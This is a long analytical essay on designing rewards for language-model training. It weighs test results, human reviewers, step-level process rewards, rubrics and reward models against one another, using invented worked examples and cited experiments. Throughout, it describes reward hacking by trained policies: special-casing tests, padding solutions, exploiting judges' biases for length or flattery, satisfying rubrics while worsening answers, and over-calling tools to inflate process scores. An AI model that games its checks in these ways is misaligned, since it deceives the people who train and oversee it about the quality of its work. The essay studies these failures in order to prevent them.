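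In the bug-fix example, suppose a careful patch is worth 1, a careless one is worth 0, and the policy starts out equally likely to write either. The best reward is then the probability that the patch was careful given both signals. This reward also needed the fewest samples, although the reasoning here does not involve sampling noise. If the trainer valued only passing the tests, the best reward would be the test result alone, and the reviewer could help only by reducing noise in the gradient.

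This kind of control reduces what tests can achieve. The example has so far assumed that the policy chooses a kind of patch and luck decides whether it passes. But a policy writes a particular text, and tests normally give the same result every time they run on it. If the policy could adjust the probability of each patch separately, training on the tests would favour all passing patches equally, careful or not. With a β of 0.2, the policy would be careful 66 percent of the time instead of 88 percent. However small β became, the share would never exceed two-thirds, the proportion of careful patches among those that passed at the start.

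Special-casing would be less of a problem. If one patch in a thousand were special-cased at the start, the share would rise to only about 1.6 in a thousand, even under a very weak penalty, because a special-cased patch that passes earns no more reward than a careful one that passes. The style score would be useful again, since 78 percent of the patches that pass with good style are careful.

Actual training falls between these extremes. A language model has to handle prompts it has never seen, and it cannot predict with certainty which of its patches will pass, so much of what it learns must be general habits. A habit of special-casing earns more reward because it passes more often, as in the example where the outcome depends on luck. With more attempts at the same prompts, the policy can also learn which outputs score well. The formula describes the end point of unrestricted optimisation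 for each prompt, and a training run may stop well short of it.

### Rewards that exaggerate

The best reward changes if the trainer does not count the KL penalty as a loss. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, model the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which the reward designer moves first and anticipates the policy's response. The designer wants only to maximise the user's average utility, and the policy responds according to the formula above.

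In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. With these values as rewards, 23 percent of answers are neutral and the average utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, 69 percent are neutral and the average utility rises to 1.69.

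Exaggeration moves the policy much further from its starting point. If the KL penalty counts as a loss, the honest reward is worth 1.16 after the penalty and the exaggerated one only 0.69. A trainer therefore has to decide whether the penalty measures real damage or is just a precaution. Wang and colleagues treat it as a precaution and limit the damage by restricting rewards to between 0 and a cap.

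They prove that the best reward under a cap gives the full cap to outputs whose utility is above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average utility that the resulting policy achieves. They tested a smoothed version on two models with about 8 billion parameters, using it to steer text generation without retraining the models. It achieved the highest average reward in every setting, though some gains were small, such as 3.33 compared with 3.23 for one standard method. GPT-4 judged its answers better than or tied with those of the alternatives about two-thirds of the time, so they were better less often than that.

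If the trainer cannot observe utility, the same proof applies to expected utility given the signals, so an extra signal helps only if it moves some outputs across the threshold. In the bug-fix example, suppose the policy can adjust each patch separately and the cap is three times β. The best reward function then rewards only patches that pass the tests and have the reviewer's approval. The policy is careful 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when the reward uses only the tests. The reviewer's opinion of failed patches is informative but has no effect on the reward. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, find the same thing for workers whose pay has a floor or a ceiling.

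## Does process supervision add information once the outcome is checked?

The reviewer in the bug-fix example judges the finished patch, but a trainer can also score the steps that led to it. By Holmström's condition, step scores are informative if they help separate sound work from lucky or invalid work once the trainer knows whether the final result is right.

In an invented example, a policy solves maths problems either by sound reasoning or by guesswork. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time and guesswork 30 percent. A step checker approves all the steps in 80 percent of sound solutions and 20 percent of guesses, whether or not the answer is right. If the policy starts out equally likely to use either method, the probability that a solution used sound reasoning is as follows.

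| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps not checked | 75% | 12.5% |
| Steps approved | 92% | 36% |
| Steps rejected | 43% | 3% |

A quarter of the right answers come from guessing, and the step checker helps identify them. A checker that only copied the result of the answer check would leave the probabilities at 75 and 12.5 percent.

This information matters only to a trainer who wants sound reasoning. A trainer who wants right answers, and can check them, already observes the outcome they value. Step scores could still help this trainer by speeding up *credit assignment*, which means working out which steps in a solution made it succeed or fail. A step score can provide information about the reasoning, faster credit assignment, or both.

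### What a step label measures

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish *correctness* labels, which record whether a step is valid in itself, from *value* labels, which record how much the step contributes to reaching the right final answer. A trainer can estimate a step's value by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many end in the right answer.

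Value labels come from the outcome check, so they mostly help with credit assignment. Suppose a policy writes a memorised answer in its first line and then invents a justification. Nearly every continuation from that line ends in the right answer, so the line gets a high value, even though a correctness label would mark the justification as wrong. Value labels can still help identify some lucky answers. If only 5 percent of continuations from a step succeed, a right answer that follows it was probably a fluke.

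Process supervision can help with credit assignment even when the outcome already shows whether the whole solution was sound. Suppose each step of a solution is right 80 percent of the time, and the answer is right only if every step is. A wrong answer does not show which steps failed, so training on the outcome makes the good steps less likely along with the bad ones. To estimate the gradient for a single step to within a tenth of its size, a trainer who sees only the answer needs about 400 solutions if there are 5 steps and about 8,800 if there are 20. A trainer who can check that step directly needs 225 in both cases.

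Outcome rewards do some credit assignment without step labels. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) cites a proof by Sullivan and Koller that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward contains an implicit process reward. For example, if several outputs in a group share an opening, their average reward estimates how good that opening is. An explicit process reward may then be redundant. But long outputs soon diverge, which leaves few shared openings to compare.

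### Paying for inputs and paying for outputs

Employers also have to choose between basing pay on inputs, meaning measures of what the worker does, and basing it on output. *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (Raith, 2008) compares the two. Input pay exposes the worker to less risk, because output depends partly on luck. But only output pay gives the worker a reason to use knowledge that the employer lacks.

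Suppose an engineer can repair a fault by method A or method B, with equal effort. Method A is the right one for 60 percent of faults. The engineer can tell which method a fault needs, but the employer can't. The right method works 90 percent of the time and the wrong one 30 percent. An engineer paid to use method A will always use it and fix 66 percent of the faults. An engineer paid for successful repairs will choose the right method each time and fix 90 percent.

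The employer can pay for both outcomes and inputs and still benefit from the engineer's knowledge, as long as the input pay is small enough. If a repair earns 1 and using method A earns a bonus of b, then on a fault that needs method B the engineer expects to earn 0.9 from B and 0.3 + b from A. The engineer therefore still chooses B when b is below 0.6.

A policy doesn't bear risk as an engineer does, so the case for input pay has to rest on information and credit assignment. The case for output pay carries over more directly. If a judge model approves only the standard way of solving a problem, a large weight on its scores will train the policy to abandon better methods that the judge doesn't recognise. Scoring steps for validity, whatever the method, avoids this in principle, but the judge must then recognise valid steps that it would not have produced itself.

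### From human labels to automatic ones

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome feedback on school-level maths word problems. Outcome feedback produced about as many right answers as process feedback and required less labelling. But the models needed process feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to get the reasoning right as well. This is what we would expect if step scores add information about soundness that the final answer lacks.

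Lightman and colleagues (2023) took step labelling to a much larger scale. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people labelled each reasoning step to produce the PRM800K dataset. Such labels train a *process reward model*, which then scores new steps without human help.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers generated labels automatically from sampled continuations. OmegaPRM keeps a tree of partial solutions and finds the first error by binary search. If continuations from the middle of a solution can still succeed, the error probably comes later, so the search moves to the second half. Yang and colleagues report that labels estimated by sampling are often worse than human ones, and that a filter combining the two improves their quality. The automatic labels also have a different meaning, because sampling estimates value,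 while a human labeller can judge correctness.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, helped to popularise rewards that check only whether the final answer is right. Process reward models have drawbacks that make this simpler approach attractive. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that a single step is hard to define when models write in so many styles. Some researchers score every token, while others merge neighbouring steps or divide the text where the model's confidence changes. Step labels also cost more to collect than answers, and noisy labels can lead to severe reward hacking.

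The same survey finds that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions, if reliable step scores are available. In reinforcement learning their advantage is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better. Picking the best of a few solutions doesn't change the policy, so the harm is limited if the reward model overrates a rare kind of bad step, but training on the same scores makes that kind of step more common.

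### Sums, averages, minimums and gates

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the total reward collected over an output, so the simplest way to use step scores is to add them up. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each approved step earns 0.1. A sound five-step solution then earns 1.5, less than the 2.0 earned by a failed solution padded with 20 true but useless steps.

The table compares this sum with three alternatives, again using invented solutions. The average adds half the fraction of approved steps to the reward for the answer. The minimum instead adds half the lowest step score, where a step scores 1 if the checker approves it and 0 otherwise. The gate rewards a right answer only if the checker approves every step.

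| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 5 of 5 steps approved | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right answer, 4 of 5 approved | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Right answer, 19 of 20 approved | 2.9 | 1.48 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 4 of 5 approved | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 20 of 20 approved | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging the step scores prevents a padded solution with a mistake from outscoring a sound one, but padding still reduces the penalty for the mistake. One invalid step lowers the reward by 0.1 in a five-step solution and by only 0.025 in a twenty-step one. Using the minimum step score removes this incentive to pad, because adding good steps can't raise the minimum.

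Both the minimum and the gate depend heavily on the checker's accuracy. If it wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid steps, a sound five-step solution passes every check 90 percent of the time, and a sound twenty-step solution only 67 percent. These rules therefore favour short solutions even when a problem needs a long one. They also give little guidance to a policy that is still failing. If the policy gets everything right once in a hundred attempts, 85 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and a gate gives these groups no gradient. A sum or an average can still give more reward to attempts that got further.

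In the first example, the gate loses information because the checker rejects one in five sound solutions. Suppose the trainer values a solution only if it is both right and sound, counts the KL penalty as a real loss, and trains a policy that can adjust each output separately. The best reward is then the probability that the solution is both right and sound. This is 0 for any wrong answer. For a right answer, it is 0.92 if the checker approves the steps and 0.43 if it rejects them. The gate replaces 0.43 with 0, which is too harsh. With a perfect checker, the best reward and the gate would be the same.

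Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested a gate under nearly these ideal conditions. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs that record which quantities depend on which others, so software can check the quantity, dependencies and value in each step of a solution. The models were small, with 100 million parameters, and had learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve given 128 attempts.

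The researchers compared an outcome reward with weighted sums of the form

R = α·(answer score) + (1 − α)·(step score)

and with a gate that paid for the answer only if every step was correct. The step score was the share of the required steps that the solution got right, so extra steps earned nothing. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any in training, step checking raised first-attempt success by 4 to 5 percent. Among the sums, an α of 0.2 gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning. The gate brought further improvement.

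Zhang and colleagues count a solution as a success only if both the steps and the answer are right, so they tested the models trained on outcomes for correct steps, which those models' reward didn't measure. The gain shows that step checks made fully correct solutions more common, but not that they produced more right answers. The checks were also far more reliable than any judge model reading ordinary prose, so the experiment is better evidence for gates with accurate checkers than for gates in general.

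### When step scores taught nothing

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) found no process reward that worked, on tasks where step scores should have been informative. In one of their two datasets, a model reads statements comparing the prices of restaurant dishes and has to work out the price of one dish. For half the questions, the researchers removed a statement needed for the calculation, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the other dataset, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a chain of logical rules, and they altered half the questions so that it does not.

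GRPO with an outcome reward trained all three models to answer "Unknown" to every price question. They got every unanswerable question right and every answerable one wrong, scoring 50 percent overall. The outcome check could not distinguish a model that had traced the statements and found a gap from one that answered "Unknown" without tracing them. The steps could have shown the difference, so they were informative by Holmström's condition.

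The researchers tried dividing the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks or step tags. They scored the steps with a judge model, by matching intermediate values against the correct ones, or with rules of thumb based on the model's uncertainty. They rewarded the answer and the reasoning separately, and also combined the two rewards with weights. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either dataset. A design that looked plausible for the price questions also differed substantially from one that suited the logic questions.

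Adding a correct worked solution to each group of outputs did help. With it, the best of the three models got 99.3 percent of the price questions right, and the other two got 65.7 and 60.6 percent. Training first on easier problems raised two of the models to 94.1 and 97.1 percent but left the smallest at 50 percent. Unlike a step score, which can only rank what the policy has already written, a worked solution gives the policy an example to learn from.

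The starting policy may explain why these results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's models had practised the same kind of arithmetic in earlier training, while the models in the deduction study initially solved fewer than 1 percent of the answerable price questions. The quality of the step check is unlikely to be the whole reason, because matching intermediate values resembles the check Zhang and colleagues used. Even with a weak starting policy, a step score should be able to reward the first few correct steps of a failed solution, so the result does count against process rewards. It is hard to judge how much, because the deduction study describes these attempts in an appendix without reporting any scores.

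### Step scores that fade

Zhao and colleagues studied much longer tasks, in which a language model edits film trailers by running commands and inspecting footage. In each of the 797 tasks, the model selects shots, puts them in order, trims them to length, or adds sound and transitions to a rough cut. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, averages 15 to 22 turns on the first three types of task and 87 on the last, called Fine Cut. A turn is one action by the model and the response from its tools.

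They trained the model for 50 updates with each of several rewards and tested it on 81 tasks from films it had not seen. The outcome reward came from automatic comparison with the real trailer, from a judge model, or from both. For process supervision, a different judge model scored each turn three times, and the researchers added the average to the outcome signal:

advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ·process advantage

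In one version, λ stayed at 0.5 throughout. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 updates, fell to zero over the next 10 and remained there.

| | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
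| Decaying process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often reached its limit before delivering anything. After about 30 updates, its process reward was still rising while its outcome reward fell. On shot selection it scored 0.482, close to the 0.478 it would have scored by selecting every available shot. Outcome training scored 0.821, and the untrained model scored 0.657.

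Extra turns did not automatically add reward, whereas padding did for the solution that earned 2.0. Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score only with scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task, so an additional turn of average quality gained nothing. This avoids rewarding length directly, but it doesn't ensure that the judge gives finishing the right weight. If another look at the footage scores better than committing to an edit, training will favour looking even when time is short. The researchers suggest that the model overused behaviour that had been helpful early in training, until it used up its budget.

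Letting the weight decay repaired most of this damage. The share of attempts cut off fell from 44.1 to 6.2 percent, and the overall score rose above that of outcome training. Nearly all of that advantage came from Fine Cut, where the score was about 45 percent higher. On the other three types, the average score was 0.568 with the decaying weight and 0.559 with outcome training.

Credit assignment is a plausible reason for this pattern. A judge model labelled the untrained model's turns as good, neutral or bad. On Fine Cut, 17 percent were good and 36 percent bad, while on the other types between 43 and 55 percent were good and at most 12 percent were bad. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each attempt mixed good and bad turns by

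2·min(good, bad)/(good + bad)

which is 0 if all the turns that aren't neutral are of one kind and 1 if they are evenly split. Fine Cut averaged 0.651 and the other types between 0.297 and 0.390. An outcome reward treats every turn in an attempt alike, so it teaches least when good and bad turns are mixed together.

Another possible reason the step scores helped most on Fine Cut is that the outcome signal there was weaker. The outcome score for Fine Cut came entirely from a judge model, while the scores for selecting and ordering shots came entirely from automatic checks. The judge that labelled the turns as good or bad also supplied the process reward, so the labels and the reward share its mistakes. The researchers compared the final model from each version by testing it four times, which does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

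More detailed feedback did not help by itself. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to imitate, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy was given reference answers, the trained model's overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When the copy was given another model's suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044 and the average attempt shortened to 11.8 turns.

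Evidence from other long tasks is also mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which step-level feedback improved agents that operate software through its visual interface. They also cite Pu and colleagues (2026), who argue that outcome rewards can be enough for long tasks if the policy explores widely.

A decaying weight suits step scores whose purpose is credit assignment. Early in training, they help the policy find behaviour that earns a good outcome. Once it has, the outcome reward can sustain that behaviour, and removing the step scores prevents the policy from optimising them at the expense of the outcome. The trainer still has to decide when to remove them. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and another task might need a different schedule.

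Decay makes less sense for step scores that provide evidence of soundness. Once those scores are gone, an outcome reward does not penalize an invalid shortcut that reaches the right answer. Good habits may persist for a while. In the trailer experiment, the model trained with a decaying weight explicitly corrected itself in 36 percent of its turns, compared with 19 percent under outcome training. The process weight had been zero for the last 20 updates. But the researchers identified these corrections only by their wording and did not check whether they were valid. A trainer who wants both benefits could let the progress scores fade and keep a gate on validity, though none of these experiments tried this.

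## What do rater judgments add to an outcome check?

Step scores describe how a solution was reached, but a rater can also judge the finished work. This judgment adds no information about the work's quality if the test result is already a sufficient statistic for it. In that case, among outputs with the same test result, a rater would approve good and bad work equally often.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to doubt that any automatic check is sufficient. An evaluator reduces many kinds of behaviour to a few scores, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. A rater is useful if they can tell apart outputs that the check scores the same.

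### Working code that projects would not accept

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It never saw the tests, which the projects' developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed all of a task's tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge into the project. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average.

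| Problem found by reviewers | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated working code from broken code but revealed little about the other problems. Only four attempts passed, so the percentages are rough, and 25 percent is a single attempt. Still, a trainer who wants code that a project can use would learn something from a reviewer. A trainer who wants only a working fix would care about poor formatting only if it indicated faulty logic, and these figures give little sign that it does.

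METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They worked on three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python software. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. Most of the model patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

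The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so their judgments were noisy. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, which would matter even to a trainer who wants only a working fix.

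METR's adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones they accept. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50 percent. But if they also accept one in ten bad patches, and all the human patches were good, only 41 percent of the model's patches are good.

Noise alone cannot explain the result, because the human patches had all passed the tests too and maintainers accepted them much more often. METR warns that this is not a fair comparison of people and models, since developers revise their work after feedback and the models had one attempt. Maintainers may also have recognised AI-written code by its style and marked it down. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

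### Tests that reject good work

A rater can also correct a test that fails a good patch. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4 percent of the audited problems.

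In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a valid solution that used another name failed at once. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

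METR found far fewer wrong rejections. Its maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests and found valid patches for only 1 of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. The 82 flawed problems OpenAI found make up 16 percent of the benchmark, and METR's sample was small and not random.

A narrow test can also pass a model for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing such a test is evidence of memory as well as skill. OpenAI's follow-up on coding benchmarks explains that developers write these tests to validate one particular change rather than to recognise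 every acceptable solution. A reviewer who reads the code can accept a solution that the developer did not think of.

### A reviewer who only repeats the tests

In the invented bug-fix example, the reviewer who reads the test result and misreports it 10 percent of the time adds no information beyond that result, whereas the original reviewer adds some by reading the code.

The reviewer who adds no information beyond the tests agrees with them 90 percent of the time, while the reviewer who reads the code agrees only 56 percent of the time. A trainer who chose raters by their agreement with the tests would therefore choose the wrong reviewer. Agreement can show that a rater is paying attention, but a rater can add information to the test results only by disagreeing with them.

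METR could not give its maintainers the usual tools for running tests, so it told them that the patches had passed automated tests. This may have made the maintainers more lenient, but it could not have led them to prefer one passing patch to another. Any such preference had to come from the code or from something else they could see about the patch.

### Raters who respond to presentation

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Its examples of bias include preferences for long answers and for flattery. Unlike noise, a bias favors features that the policy can learn to produce.

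In another invented case, a reviewer sees only patches that have passed the tests and approves 90 percent of those with a clear written explanation and 40 percent of the rest, regardless of the code. If 60 percent of careful patches and 30 percent of careless ones have a clear explanation, the reviewer approves 70 percent of the careful patches and 55 percent of the careless ones, so the approvals look informative about care.

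The reviewer's approvals are informative about care only because careful patches happen to have better explanations. If approval earns half a point, a clear explanation adds 0.25 to any patch's average reward, while care adds nothing if the explanation stays the same. A policy that can improve its explanations without improving its code therefore has an incentive to do so, as in the multitask problem. The trainer could discover this by comparing careful and careless patches with equally clear explanations. The reviewer would approve both kinds equally often.

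### Letting the checker decide first

A trainer who has both an automatic checker and a reward model still has to combine them. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing the two on 750 responses to maths problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The last column below is J, the average reward for a right answer minus the average for a wrong one, calculated here from the paper's figures.

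| Evaluator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Reward model, low pass mark | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, high pass mark | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The best checker accepted no wrong answers, so the reward model could add nothing about the correctness of accepted answers. But about a quarter of the answers the checker rejected were right. If the checker and the reward model make their mistakes independently, a rejected answer is right 54 percent of the time when it reaches the reward model's high pass mark and 13 percent of the time when it doesn't. So the reward model is still informative, mainly about rejected answers, even though it is less reliable than the checker.

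In the method that Tao and colleagues propose, the checker accepts or rejects each answer, and the reward model ranks the answers within each category. Accepted answers receive between 1 − β and 1 + β and rejected ones between −α and α, with both constants set at 0.05 or 0.1. A rejected answer therefore never receives more than an accepted one, however highly the reward model scores it. The ranking also provides a gradient when all the answers in a group pass or all fail, which a checker alone cannot provide.

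The experiment used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 2,000 problems of each kind. The scores are averages over four tests that are easy to check and two that are hard to check. On the two hard-to-check tests, GPT-4o compared the model's answers to a reference.

| Training problems | Test problems | Checker only | Reward model only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
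| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |

Combining the checker with the reward model always gave the best results, but training on easy-to-check problems worked better than training on hard-to-check ones, even on hard-to-check tests. The reward model did not fully make up for an unreliable checker. Tao and colleagues selected the hard-to-check training problems because generated answers failed the checker, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check.

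Adding the two signals together did not help. With three weights, the sum scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy-to-check tests, compared with 58.3 for the checker alone. On one of the hard-to-check tests, it scored between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the checker and 73.2 for the combined method. Whether an informative signal is useful can therefore depend on the formula it is used in, as Holmström warned about linear contracts.

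Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones, which fits the checker's tendency to reject correct answers. But this comparison used the easy-to-check training problems, where the checker should rarely make that mistake. The reward model may instead have helped mostly by distinguishing nearly right answers from badly wrong ones.

The limits on the reward model's influence are also weaker than they look. When every answer in a group fails, all the rewards lie between −α and α. If the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, as in the standard GRPO formula, α cancels out, so the reward model alone determines the update and a small α doesn't shrink it.

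That could be dangerous, because training on the reward model alone sometimes failed badly. On the hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100, and was close to zero by step 150. The score of 55.1 in the table presumably comes from before such a collapse.

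Tao and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could predict the checker's verdicts. In the median group, it scored a random accepted answer above a random rejected one 92 percent of the time. They take this as support for using it to rank answers within each category, but a reward model that only reproduced the checker's verdicts would get a perfect result on this test and be unable to rank answers within a category. The better evidence for using the reward model this way is that the combined method beat the checker.

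### Discarding what does not predict preference

A reward model trained on people's choices may latch on to features such as length that happen to go with the chosen answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to filter out such features. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short internal representation Z before scoring it. In simplified form, training maximises

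I(Z; preference) − γ·I(Z; answers)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and γ sets the price of keeping information. The first term keeps whatever helps to predict people's choices, and the second discards the rest.

This filtering is close to a search for a sufficient statistic. If the filter's output, Z, keeps everything that predicts the preference, the full answer adds no information about the preference once Z is known. With a positive penalty on retained information, though, the filter may also discard features that are only slightly informative, which would be kept under Holmström's principle.

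A more serious difficulty is that Z summarises the evidence about the rater's preference rather than the quality of the work. If people prefer long answers even when the extra text is worthless, length predicts their choices, so the filter may keep it. The method can remove the reward model's errors about what raters prefer, but not the raters' own biases.

Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that answers that exploited the reward model tended to have unusual values of Z compared with answers from before reinforcement learning. They therefore penalise answers in proportion to how unusual they are, which restricts the policy less than a KL penalty on every token. GPT-4 judged that the filtered reward model led to better answers than a standard one, and that adding the penalty improved them further. GPT-4 also identified the exploitative answers, so faults that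 it overlooks would not show up in either result. An unusual answer may also be unusually good, and the penalty would still lower its reward.

### Breaking a judgment into criteria

A rubric lists what a judge should look for. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually working from a reference answer. A smaller judge model then scored the policy's answers. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. An outcome check is the special case with a single criterion.

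In this version, essential criteria have a weight of 1 and optional ones 0.3, so meeting four optional criteria more than makes up for missing an essential one. A gate that gives no reward to answers missing an essential criterion would prevent this. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting to the judge.

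On 1,000 medical conversations, a policy trained on a judge's plain ratings scored 23.9 percent. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7 percent, and giving it a rubric written without a reference raised it to 32.0 percent. A rubric written from a reference reached 35.9 percent. Reference and rubric each added about 8 points alone but only 12 together, so their contributions partly overlapped.

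In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and scored the medical answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, rather than better answers. Multiple-choice science questions provide a more independent test. On those, the best rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 7 percent over plain ratings, compared with up to 31 percent on the medical conversations.

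Rubrics may help even when an outcome check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in maths solutions even when an outcome check would accept the solution. It also reports that mixing checks and rubrics worked better than using either alone. But in that experiment the checks applied to questions with definite answers and the rubrics to open-ended ones, so the result does not show that a rubric adds information about an answer that a check has already scored.

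A rubric can also fail when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its starting version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it. The model had learned to include what the rubric listed, but its answers had become less accurate, relevant or concise. A better judge cannot fix that if it uses the same rubric, because the criteria do not penalise those faults.

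Researchers have tried to repair both the judging and the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the cause could be a bias towards length, because answers can keep getting longer. It cannot be a constant bias, which would shift every score equally. As a remedy, the method leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

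### When the rater comes first

Some tasks have no outcome check to start from. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer, as with a long mathematical proof. A rater's judgment is then the natural first signal, and a later automatic check is useful only if it adds information to that judgment.

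The order in which signals are added changes how much each one appears to add. In the bug-fix example, adding the reviewer to the tests saves at most 90 of the 500 patches needed to estimate the gradient. A trainer who starts with only the reviewer needs 2,300 patches for the same precision, and adding the tests saves about 1,890, although both trainers end up with the same two signals.

Tang and colleagues' training method needs no rater if someone has already written a good answer. It rewards a chain of reasoning according to how probable it makes that reference answer, and also trains the model to produce the answer. On maths problems with checkable answers, it worked as well as rewarding correct ones. On proofs, it made the reference proofs more probable than ordinary imitation did. This measures closeness to the reference rather than validity, so a sound proof that takes a different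 approach could receive little reward. A rater who can follow an unfamiliar proof would therefore still add information.

A later check may add nothing if raters have already checked the same thing. Suppose people rate research reports, and a trainer then builds a program that tests whether each citation supports the claim next to it. If the raters open every link and judge the citations accurately, their ratings already reflect the program's result, and the program adds little beyond speed. If they check only that citations are present, a report with invented support can get the same rating as an honest one, and the program can distinguish the two.

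## What happens when auxiliary metrics are added to the reward?

Trainers often add auxiliary metrics, such as an answer's length, its format or the clicks it gets, to the scores from tests and raters. Each metric can be an objective term, which trainers value for itself, or an evidence term, which they value for what it indicates.

| Metric | As an objective term | As an evidence term |
|---|---|---|
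| Length | Users want short replies, or tokens cost money | Long answers may be thorough, or padded |
| Format | Other software has to read the output | Tidy work may be careful work |
| Thumbs-up | The designer wants users to be pleased | Answers that please may have helped |
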